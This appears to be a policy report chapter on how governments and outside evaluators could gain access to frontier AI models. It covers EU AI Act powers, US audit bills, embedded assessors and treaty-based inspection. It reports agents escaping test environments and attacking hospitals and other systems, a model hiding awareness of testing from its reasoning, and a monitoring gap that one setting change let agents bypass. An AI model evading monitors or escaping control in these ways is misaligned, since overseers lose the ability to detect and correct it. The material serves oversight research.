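Research before release is a larger gap. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the exclusion gives developers a strong argument against this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab 48), so a court may have to decide.

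Because of this exclusion, the Commission would have struggled to use Article 92 to demand access to the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic had not made that model available outside the United States.

Some internal deployment may still fall under the Act. A model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system for the company's own use in the EU. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A frontier model used for accounting in a Munich office might therefore count, but the same model used only in San Francisco would not. If the Munich staff used the model only for AI research, the company could invoke the research exclusion.

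The Commission can still ask about earlier events once a model is on sale. In September 2027 it could request the records of the 24 May alert, when Heron's monitor detected agents breaking into other systems. The records might explain the attack on the hospital, but they would come too late to prevent it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills part of this gap through voluntary commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta declined to sign when it came out.

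Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to assess risks during development and complete a full assessment before release. They also promise to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each model with systemic risk. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. After release, evaluators should get free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

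These commitments could give outside evaluators access before release, when the Commission's right of access is doubtful. But the company chooses the evaluator, and it does not have to choose the AI Office or another government institute. The AI Office receives the company's report on the model around the time of release, so it may learn of a problem only when the model is already on sale.

The Code also has less legal weight than the Act. A recital in the Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that following one does not create a presumption of legal compliance. Signatories can use the Code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that breaks a commitment in the Code has not necessarily broken the law, but it would have to show that it met its legal duties another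 way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

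The AI Office used its powers for the first time within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August and describes two groups:

- Safety requests asked about security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include some of the most advanced developers.
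- Copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". This is slightly puzzling, because under the new rules for AI systems companies need not answer a simple request, although they can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, however, Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one, so the title alone probably would not release a developer from answering.

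Pressure increased after OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

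Arab 48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the replies concern safety and security, but Mondaq links the same number to copyright, so it is unclear how many frontier developers have answered the safety questions. The presence of Chinese companies is still significant because a right of access tied to the EU market covers them on the same terms as American ones, while an institute that depends on agreements would have to persuade each company separately.

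By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any refusal of access by a model developer, or any fine against one. The AI Office has made its first requests for information, but its right to obtain access to a model remains untested.

### Slow procedures, few testers and delayed releases

Critics of the European approach can point to how long enforcement takes. The Heron case lasts just over five months from the hospital's report to the fine, but real cases may take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. Frontier developers might release several generations of models in that time.

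Obtaining access need not take as long as imposing a fine. The Commission sets the deadline for providing a model, and a company that expects to lose in court has a reason to meet it. The fine mainly serves to make that deadline credible. The Commission has also shown that it will penalise large American companies. According to etailment, it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act.

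Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identified exaggerated claims of trade secrecy as another obstacle. A developer could mark thousands of pages as confidential and make officials dispute each one. Under its procedural rules, the Commission may treat information as non-confidential if a company fails to justify such a claim in time. That should limit the tactic, though AI Office staff would still have to read the pages.

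The Commission may find a shortage of expert testers harder to fix than slow procedures. In September 2026, a month after gaining the right to demand model weights, it was still building its test environments. Outside experts can help, and the Commission could test a model on the developer's infrastructure without having to store it. But it would still need enough technical staff to decide what to ask for and to recognise a misleading answer. AISI has more experience of testing frontier models but much weaker legal powers.

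Developers can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed releases suggest that delays have been modest so far, but they could grow if evaluations became long or unpredictable. Supporters can answer that most developers want European customers.

This reply is reasonable for ordinary commercial models but weaker for the most dangerous ones, because a right based on market access works best when the people at risk are in the same place as the customers. If a company kept a highly capable cyberattack model in the United States and sold it to nobody in Europe, it would give up some revenue, and the Commission would lose its legal basis for demanding access, even though the model's agents could still break into a hospital in Lyon.

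### Sharing findings outside the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, source code and information that affects public security. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Recital 167 extends the duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act.

The same article lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have agreed to arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate developers, so it is uncertain whether they would qualify. If Parliament created the regulator that HC 689 proposes, that regulator would be a more obvious partner, and its agreement with the EU could specify what information it may pass to AISI.

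The AI Office can share its testing methods, and any findings that contain no protected information, without a confidentiality arrangement. If the AI Office discovered that Heron attacks other systems when its tools fail, it could probably warn AISI about the behaviour and describe the test, which AISI could repeat on the public version. To send AISI the weights or the company's internal logs, the AI Office would need either the company's consent or a confidentiality arrangement that covered them.

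## The case for independent evaluators required by law

The AI Office's shortage of testers is one reason to consider a fourth approach, which would leave the state with less work. The law would require developers to give access to qualified outside evaluators, who would do most of the examining and send their results to the government.

Outside groups such as METR already evaluate some frontier AI models, but only on terms that the developers accept. A statute would settle who qualifies as an evaluator, what evaluators may see and who reads the findings.

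### What private evaluators could add

A public institute has to hire and operate within a government budget. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a private industry of commercial and non-profit auditors, partly so that the public does not depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. If developers paid for the audits, the number of auditors could grow with the number of models. Several of the authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have a stake in the proposal.

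Requiring independent evaluators by law may add little evaluation capacity in the short run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside companies, but acknowledges that few organisations can do this and that those few might have to take staff off pre-release testing. Private evaluators would also recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI. A legal duty would give them steady income and a reason to train more people, but capacity would probably take more than a year or two to grow.

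Developers may be less afraid of a private evaluator than of the state. A company might worry that a government examiner would pass its training methods to an intelligence agency or a favoured competitor. A private evaluator can work on the company's own machines and give the government a report without giving it the model. But officials may want to check the report, and the main federal bill in the United States would let them demand its full text and the material behind it.

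Evaluators based inside a company can also see signs during training that disappear before release. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that, as OpenAI trained its o3 model, the share of cases where the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. The finished model might show no sign of such a trend, because a model can learn to leave such remarks out of its written reasoning.

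### Illinois and the two federal texts

Illinois has already passed a law requiring outside audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. A company may release several models between audits.

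The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create two separate duties for AI developers. A developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", an evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce.

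The licensed evaluator could obtain unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and its work would also cover models the developer never releases. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether the plan was enough.

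The evaluator would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could get a hearing inside the department but could not normally go to court until the order became final.

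A developer that refused to give an evaluator access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The hypothetical company that stood to gain £35 million by refusing a test might still refuse for a month, since the penalty would be at most $30 million over 30 days. But the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and few companies would defy a court for long.

Anthropic has written its own draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models. They would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1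 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators? | The Department of Commerce, by licence | The Department of Commerce, by registration |
| How soon must they report imminent danger? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
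| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
| What happens to state laws? | States could not impose new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | It would override some state laws on the same subjects |

Suppose an evaluator decides on a Friday that a model is about to cause serious harm. Under either text, the department would have to be told by Monday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that day, without the usual notice to the company if there was no time for it. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would first have to persuade a judge.

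A judge would protect developers from a government that used safety as a pretext, a reasonable concern after the abrupt export directive of June 2026. But the judge would need persuasive evidence quickly, and evidence about what a model might do is often uncertain. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the draft set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relayed this criticism and said the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem because it would probably end the Illinois audits.

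### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised and done

Anthropic's chief executive had already offered to admit evaluators without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whatever other companies did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

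Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. By mid-November OpenAI had announced an arrangement that Zvi's *AI #195* called "somewhat embedded" and the later *AI #197* called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". This cautious wording suggests the arrangement may fall short of Altman's promise. Evaluators were working inside Anthropic by the end of the month, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

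On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the principles include embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. InfoCom reports that his main reason for wanting a law is that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

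Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets this as opposition to broad federal pre-emption, which is hard to reconcile with the draft Anthropic had given Congress weeks before.

After the first essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race while calling for restraint. This is a strong argument against relying on pledges, but a weaker one against a statute if legislators, not Anthropic, decide what the evaluators may see and publish.

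### How an embedded assessment works

METR spent three weeks on site at Anthropic in March 2026 and found a gap in the automated monitors that flag suspicious behaviour by the company's internal agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing one setting removed the label. An agent that made this change could have avoided most monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

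An assessor draws on three kinds of evidence: the company's systems, its staff and its documents. Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch agents that try to leave a test environment. An assessor might check the claim like this:

1. Read the company's own tests of the monitors and find out which agents they cover.
2. Instruct an agent to attempt a harmless escape, and see whether a monitor flags it.
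3. Follow the flag to find out whether a person reads it, and how soon.
4. Ask the staff on duty how they handled earlier flags, and compare their answers with the incident log.
5. Repeat the escape after the company says it has fixed any faults.

A correct figure can still mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal activity, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who asked what the missing fraction contained might have found this gap before the attack.

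Staff can tell an assessor about unwritten practices, but they may also become guarded or move sensitive conversations out of the assessor's sight. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to compare several kinds of evidence. They prefer continuous assessment because a company's systems change so often, and they propose detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would have to say which recommendations it would adopt and explain any refusal to give an assessor information.

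Under a voluntary arrangement, the assessor's warnings may never leave the company. METR's published account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had declined to fix the faults. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and then to government if both fail to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, every regular report would instead go straight to the government.

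### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits may both end with "no serious problems found" and deserve very different levels of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

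Brundage and colleagues say the first level matches the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would require greater access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

A law could therefore require a named level of assurance and raise it as methods improve. But no audit can yet rule out deception by a determined developer, so a clean report would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

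### What bank examiners do differently

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Charnock and colleagues note that in the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion. An examiner who suspects that a bank's property loans are riskier than it admits can read the loan files, question the staff who approved them and compare the answers with the bank's own forecasts. If the examiner is right, the regulator can order the bank to hold more capital or to stop lending.

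An AI assessor could use similar methods to check a developer's monitors. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. They also have measurable standards, such as a minimum ratio of capital to risky assets, while there is no agreed limit on how often a monitor may miss a dangerous agent. A licensed evaluator hired by the developer is more like the private firm that audits a bank's accounts. Large banks have both private auditors and public examiners, so the comparison supports having outsiders on site but does not show that private evaluators can replace a public institute.

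Banking also shows that knowing about a problem may not be enough to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer's money

The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. AI evaluators paid by the developers they assess could face worse pressure to go easy on clients, because they would have so few possible clients. If an evaluator worked for only two large developers, a harsh report on one could cost it half its income.

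The federal bill would bar payments that depend on an audit's result and require licensed evaluators to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

After Enron, Congress created a body to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Charnock and colleagues would add cooling-off periods before evaluators could join a company they had assessed, and would rotate assessors so that they did not grow too close to the company's staff.

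None of this stops developers from choosing their own evaluators. A better arrangement would have developers pay a levy and the government assign the evaluator. Banks similarly pay fees to the Comptroller of the Currency for their supervision but cannot pick a more lenient examiner.

### Rules that the developer can rewrite

An audit against a company's own framework is also weak because the company can change the framework. Suppose it promises in 2028 to test every model for cyber skills before staff use it, and in 2029 changes "staff" to "customers". An auditor could truthfully report full compliance in both years, even though the company had stopped testing models before its staff used them.

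*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. In 64% of material changes, that account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% when a vague mention was accepted as enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about these (70% were unclear) than about changes that strengthened one (52%).

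These figures need some caution because an AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu individually checked only about a third of the entries, and no second person coded them independently. Anthropic has also published marked-up versions of its main framework since version 2.2, so readers can find every change there. Even the lenient figure, though, would mean companies failed to mention almost a third of important changes.

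California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Zhu argues that a justification explains why a framework changed but may not show what changed, and proposes that companies also publish an itemised list of the changes. This would take little effort, and an auditor could see at once, for example, that "staff" had been changed to "customers".

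A list would not stop a company from weakening its rules, so the law also needs a standard the company does not control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate and whether the companies followed them. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expected the model to cure diseases. Specific requirements, such as a maximum time before a person reviews a serious alert, would be easier to audit.

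### Governments outside the United States

Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators' reports would go to the Department of Commerce, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general. AISI would get the version that the developer had to publish within 30 days. The developer could remove trade secrets and details of its safeguards from that version, and the removed material might include much of what AISI most wanted to know. If an evaluator found that Heron's agents were likely to attack hospitals in Lyon, the bill would not require it to warn France.

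Foreign governments would still learn more from a redacted report than from a model on the market. The European Commission could probably also request the full report under Article 91 of the AI Act if needed to assess compliance. Britain has no similar power, so it would depend on the developer or the US government to share the report. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to warn any country facing an imminent risk, and by letting trusted foreign institutes read the full reports in confidence.

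### What a public institute would still have to do

Someone in government has to judge whether an evaluator's methods are good enough for a licence. The FRONTIER Act gives this task to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who could also order extra assessments to check an evaluator's findings. A technical institute could help by repeating a sample of each evaluator's tests. If an evaluator found no way past a model's safeguards in a month and the institute found one in a day, the government would have reason to review the evaluator's licence.

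The institute would also keep the tests that depend on secret knowledge, such as those on chemical weapons. Congress could make these CAISI tests compulsory and leave most other work to private evaluators. If the institute received reports on every large developer, it could compare the reports and might notice that three companies had the same fault, even if each evaluator had seen it only once.

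A licensed American evaluator is unlikely to be allowed to work on site at a developer in Hangzhou, so AISI and CAISI would still have to test Chinese models themselves. They could usually do this only after the models were released.

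## The case for international inspection

Foreign examiners could work inside a developer in Hangzhou only if the Chinese government agreed, and it would presumably ask for the same right in San Francisco. Supporters of international inspection want to make that exchange by treaty. Each developer's home state would consent in advance and could withdraw its consent only by openly breaking or leaving the treaty.

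*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for such agreements and the reasons researchers give for preferring them to national laws. Checking compliance probably requires several countries to cooperate, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Harm can also cross borders. Australia had no say in how OpenAI contained the agent that broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal. If states compete without an agreement, each may neglect safety to keep up with the others.

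A promise alone would not end that competition. Suppose the United States and China both agreed to stop training any model that escaped from a test. Each would worry that the other was continuing in secret, and a government that stopped alone would fall behind a rival it distrusted. With inspectors checking both countries, each could keep its promise without having to take the other's word.

Countries without frontier developers have a further reason to want a treaty. Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes, but it cannot threaten to close a market as large as Europe's, and it lacks the ties to Washington that helped Britain get access restored. A developer or its government could ignore a Kenyan request with little consequence. Under a treaty, Kenya could be entitled to findings as a member.

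### Home-state testing with shared results

The lightest design needs no foreign inspectors. Each government tests the models developed in its own country and other governments accept the results, much as the Bletchley statement envisaged in 2023. It could work like this:

1. The governments agree on the tests, the computing budget for them and what a report must contain.
2. The home institute tests each new model before release, with its filters on and off.
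3. It sends the report to the other governments through a secure channel, without details that would help an attacker.
4. The other governments recognise the report, which means they rely on it as if their own institute had written it.
5. If a result looks doubtful, they can ask the home institute to repeat the test while their own staff watch.

Drug regulators already do something similar. Since July 2019, the United States and every EU member state have been able to rely on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines, so American officials do not have to inspect a French plant themselves. Each side first assessed whether the other's inspectors were good enough.

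Aviation shows the risk of relying on another country's safety checks. Regulators around the world largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 Max, much of which the US authorities had delegated to Boeing employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people. European regulators carried out their own review before they let the aircraft fly again in January 2021.

A government that recognised CAISI's results would be relying on a poorly funded institute in a country whose president wants American developers to win. It would also be hard to know whom to rely on in China, because the Chinese counterpart to the institutes, presented in February 2025, is a network of existing research bodies and not a single government tester. Shared testing would still be worth having, since a brief report from CAISI before release would give Kenya more information than it gets now, but the design works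 best between allies, who have the least need of inspection.

### A treaty with a computing threshold

Scholefield and colleagues would give other governments a say in whether development continues. Their proposed treaty would set a computing threshold and subject any developer that trained a model above it to rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its governance (how it makes and checks decisions about risk). They would need to examine all three, since a model can pass every test and still be easy to steal.

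An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, which the existing network cannot do. In the invented case of Heron, such a network could have learned in May that the model's agents were breaking into other systems, and stopped the training run.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the main threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The lowest threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on one subject for a page, and GPT-4 would have exceeded even the highest.

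Any fixed threshold would also go out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Miotti and Wasil, whose draft treaty has the lowest threshold, want governments to meet at least once a year to revise it. Heim and Koessler, who study computing thresholds, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Diplomats rarely agree that quickly, so a treaty would probably have to let a technical committee set the threshold.

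A pause would be harder to agree on than a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test of dangerous skill is not necessarily dangerous, though failing the test probably means it is safe in that respect. For example, a model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince sceptical politicians, such as a randomised trial of what beginners can do with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe.

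If a treaty required the network to prove danger, the home state could dispute the evidence for months while training continued. Requiring developers to prove safety might block every large model, because current evaluations cannot provide that proof. A workable rule might require a pause only after specific events, such as a model escaping from a test environment, and let training resume once inspectors had confirmed that the problem was fixed.

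The voting rule matters just as much. If a pause required unanimity, the United States could veto it to protect OpenAI, and China could do the same for DeepSeek. If a majority were enough, both would have to let smaller countries halt their most valuable companies, and neither has shown any sign of agreeing to that.

### An agency built in phases

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes starting with national laws and adding international checks gradually. Each state would require its developers to give notice before a large training run, describe how they protect their weights, report their large data centres and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would also promote research and help spread the benefits of AI, giving countries without developers another reason to join.

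The agency would grow out of the existing network in five phases:

1. Institutes run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop the international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to develop safeguards, which in nuclear treaties are the checks that show whether a state is keeping its promises.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance with those safeguards.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

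Institutes and governments have largely completed the first two phases. The network's July 2026 guidance might contribute to the third, but doesn't bind any state. The fourth phase is the first to require real consent, because a government would have to let outsiders judge how well it supervises its own companies.

Belfield would use advanced chips as the incentive. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the chips only if the agency had certified its rules. This might persuade a country that wants large data centres and cannot make its own chips. It would have less effect on China, which is building a domestic chip industry and, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s that Washington allows it to buy.

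The United States would also have to be willing to sell China the chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and would be content if it got none. China would have little reason to admit inspectors in return for chips it might never receive.

Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build. His case for them also assumes that progress will continue to need ever more computing. If developers could train frontier models with far fewer chips, or spread the work across many small sites, an agency that monitored chips and data centres would miss the training.

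### How nuclear and chemical inspectors get in

Inspection treaties give inspectors several kinds of access, each with its own conditions. The nuclear rules come from the standard safeguards agreement of 1972, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from an Additional Protocol that its board approved in 1997. The chemical rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The last column gives an illustrative version for AI.

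| Step | Nuclear | Chemical | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state lists its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it | The state lists any weapons, and the industrial sites that handle certain chemicals | The state lists large data centres and planned training runs |
| Routine inspection | A day's notice for the most sensitive material, usually a week elsewhere | Two to five days' notice at most industrial plants | Visits to data centres, and tests at agreed points in training |
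| Undeclared sites | The agency can ask for a special inspection, or use the protocol to visit other places at 24 hours' notice | A member can request a challenge inspection | Visits to an unlisted site after unexplained chip purchases |
| Challenge by another state | No separate procedure | Any member can name any site in another member state, which gets at least 12 hours' notice | One government asks inspectors to visit a rival's laboratory |
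| Managed access | The host can protect commercial secrets but cannot prevent a credible check | The host can cover equipment and remove papers | Examiners test the model on the company's machines and leave with the results |
| Finding of breach | A board of 35 states, which can report to the UN Security Council | A council of 41 states and a conference of all members, which can take grave cases to the UN | A council of member states |

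Both systems operate on a large scale. The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 states and carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and visits a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical convention, has 193 members and inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. Its inspectors also watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which took until July 2023.

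Iraq showed why inspectors need access to undeclared sites. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. In November 1990 they correctly found that none of it was missing. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and from mid-1991 they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

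An AI inspectorate limited to declared models could likewise miss a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

The Additional Protocol was the IAEA's main response to Iraq, but a state has to accept it separately. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in 2016 and stopped in February 2021, much as a developer can withdraw voluntary access. Even a binding right to inspect does not guarantee inspectors entry. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency did not get its inspection, but its board reported the case to the Security Council, and other governments had a clear warning.

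The chemical convention's challenge inspection is the strongest of these powers. When a member state requests one, the OPCW's council can block it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state cannot veto the inspection, but it can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. An AI treaty could use the same rule to stop a home state from shielding its developers.

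No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. The power to request one may still have deterred some cheating, but an AI treaty should not depend on one government being willing to accuse another. Regular inspections and random selection would not require an accusation.

Managed access makes such intrusive visits tolerable. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and restrict the analysis of samples to whether a banned chemical is present. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

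The host may also log off its computers. This makes sense at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but an AI inspector would need the computers running. An AI treaty could therefore borrow the principle of managed access but would need new procedures.

### Where AI differs from uranium and chemicals

Nuclear inspection relies heavily on counting. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors measure what a state has and look for anything missing. This works because the same plutonium cannot be in two places, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, so counting would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

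Inspectors could count AI chips. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many of the steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A government would struggle to hide a site of that size from satellites.

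Inspectors could count chips to learn who could train the next large model, but they could not use the count to learn who had a copy of an existing one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. They would therefore have to find a dangerous model before anyone published or stole its weights, whereas the IAEA can still hope to find missing plutonium years later.

Software also leaves less physical evidence than nuclear material does. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Uranium particles can stay on surfaces for years after a host has cleaned a building. A data centre that trained a forbidden model last month may look the same today as one that ran a chatbot. Deleting the logs might take minutes, and an inspector checking vehicles at the gate would not see someone transfer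 the model's weights over a network.

Some technical measures could reduce this problem. Belfield describes a proposal to send unpredictable mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test reveals nothing to the auditor about the chip's legitimate work. Inspectors would need a reliable register of where the chips are to use this method.

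The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspection only at sites they offer. A similar exemption for AI would leave out almost every developer that matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because its duties apply equally to all members, including those that had the largest stockpiles.

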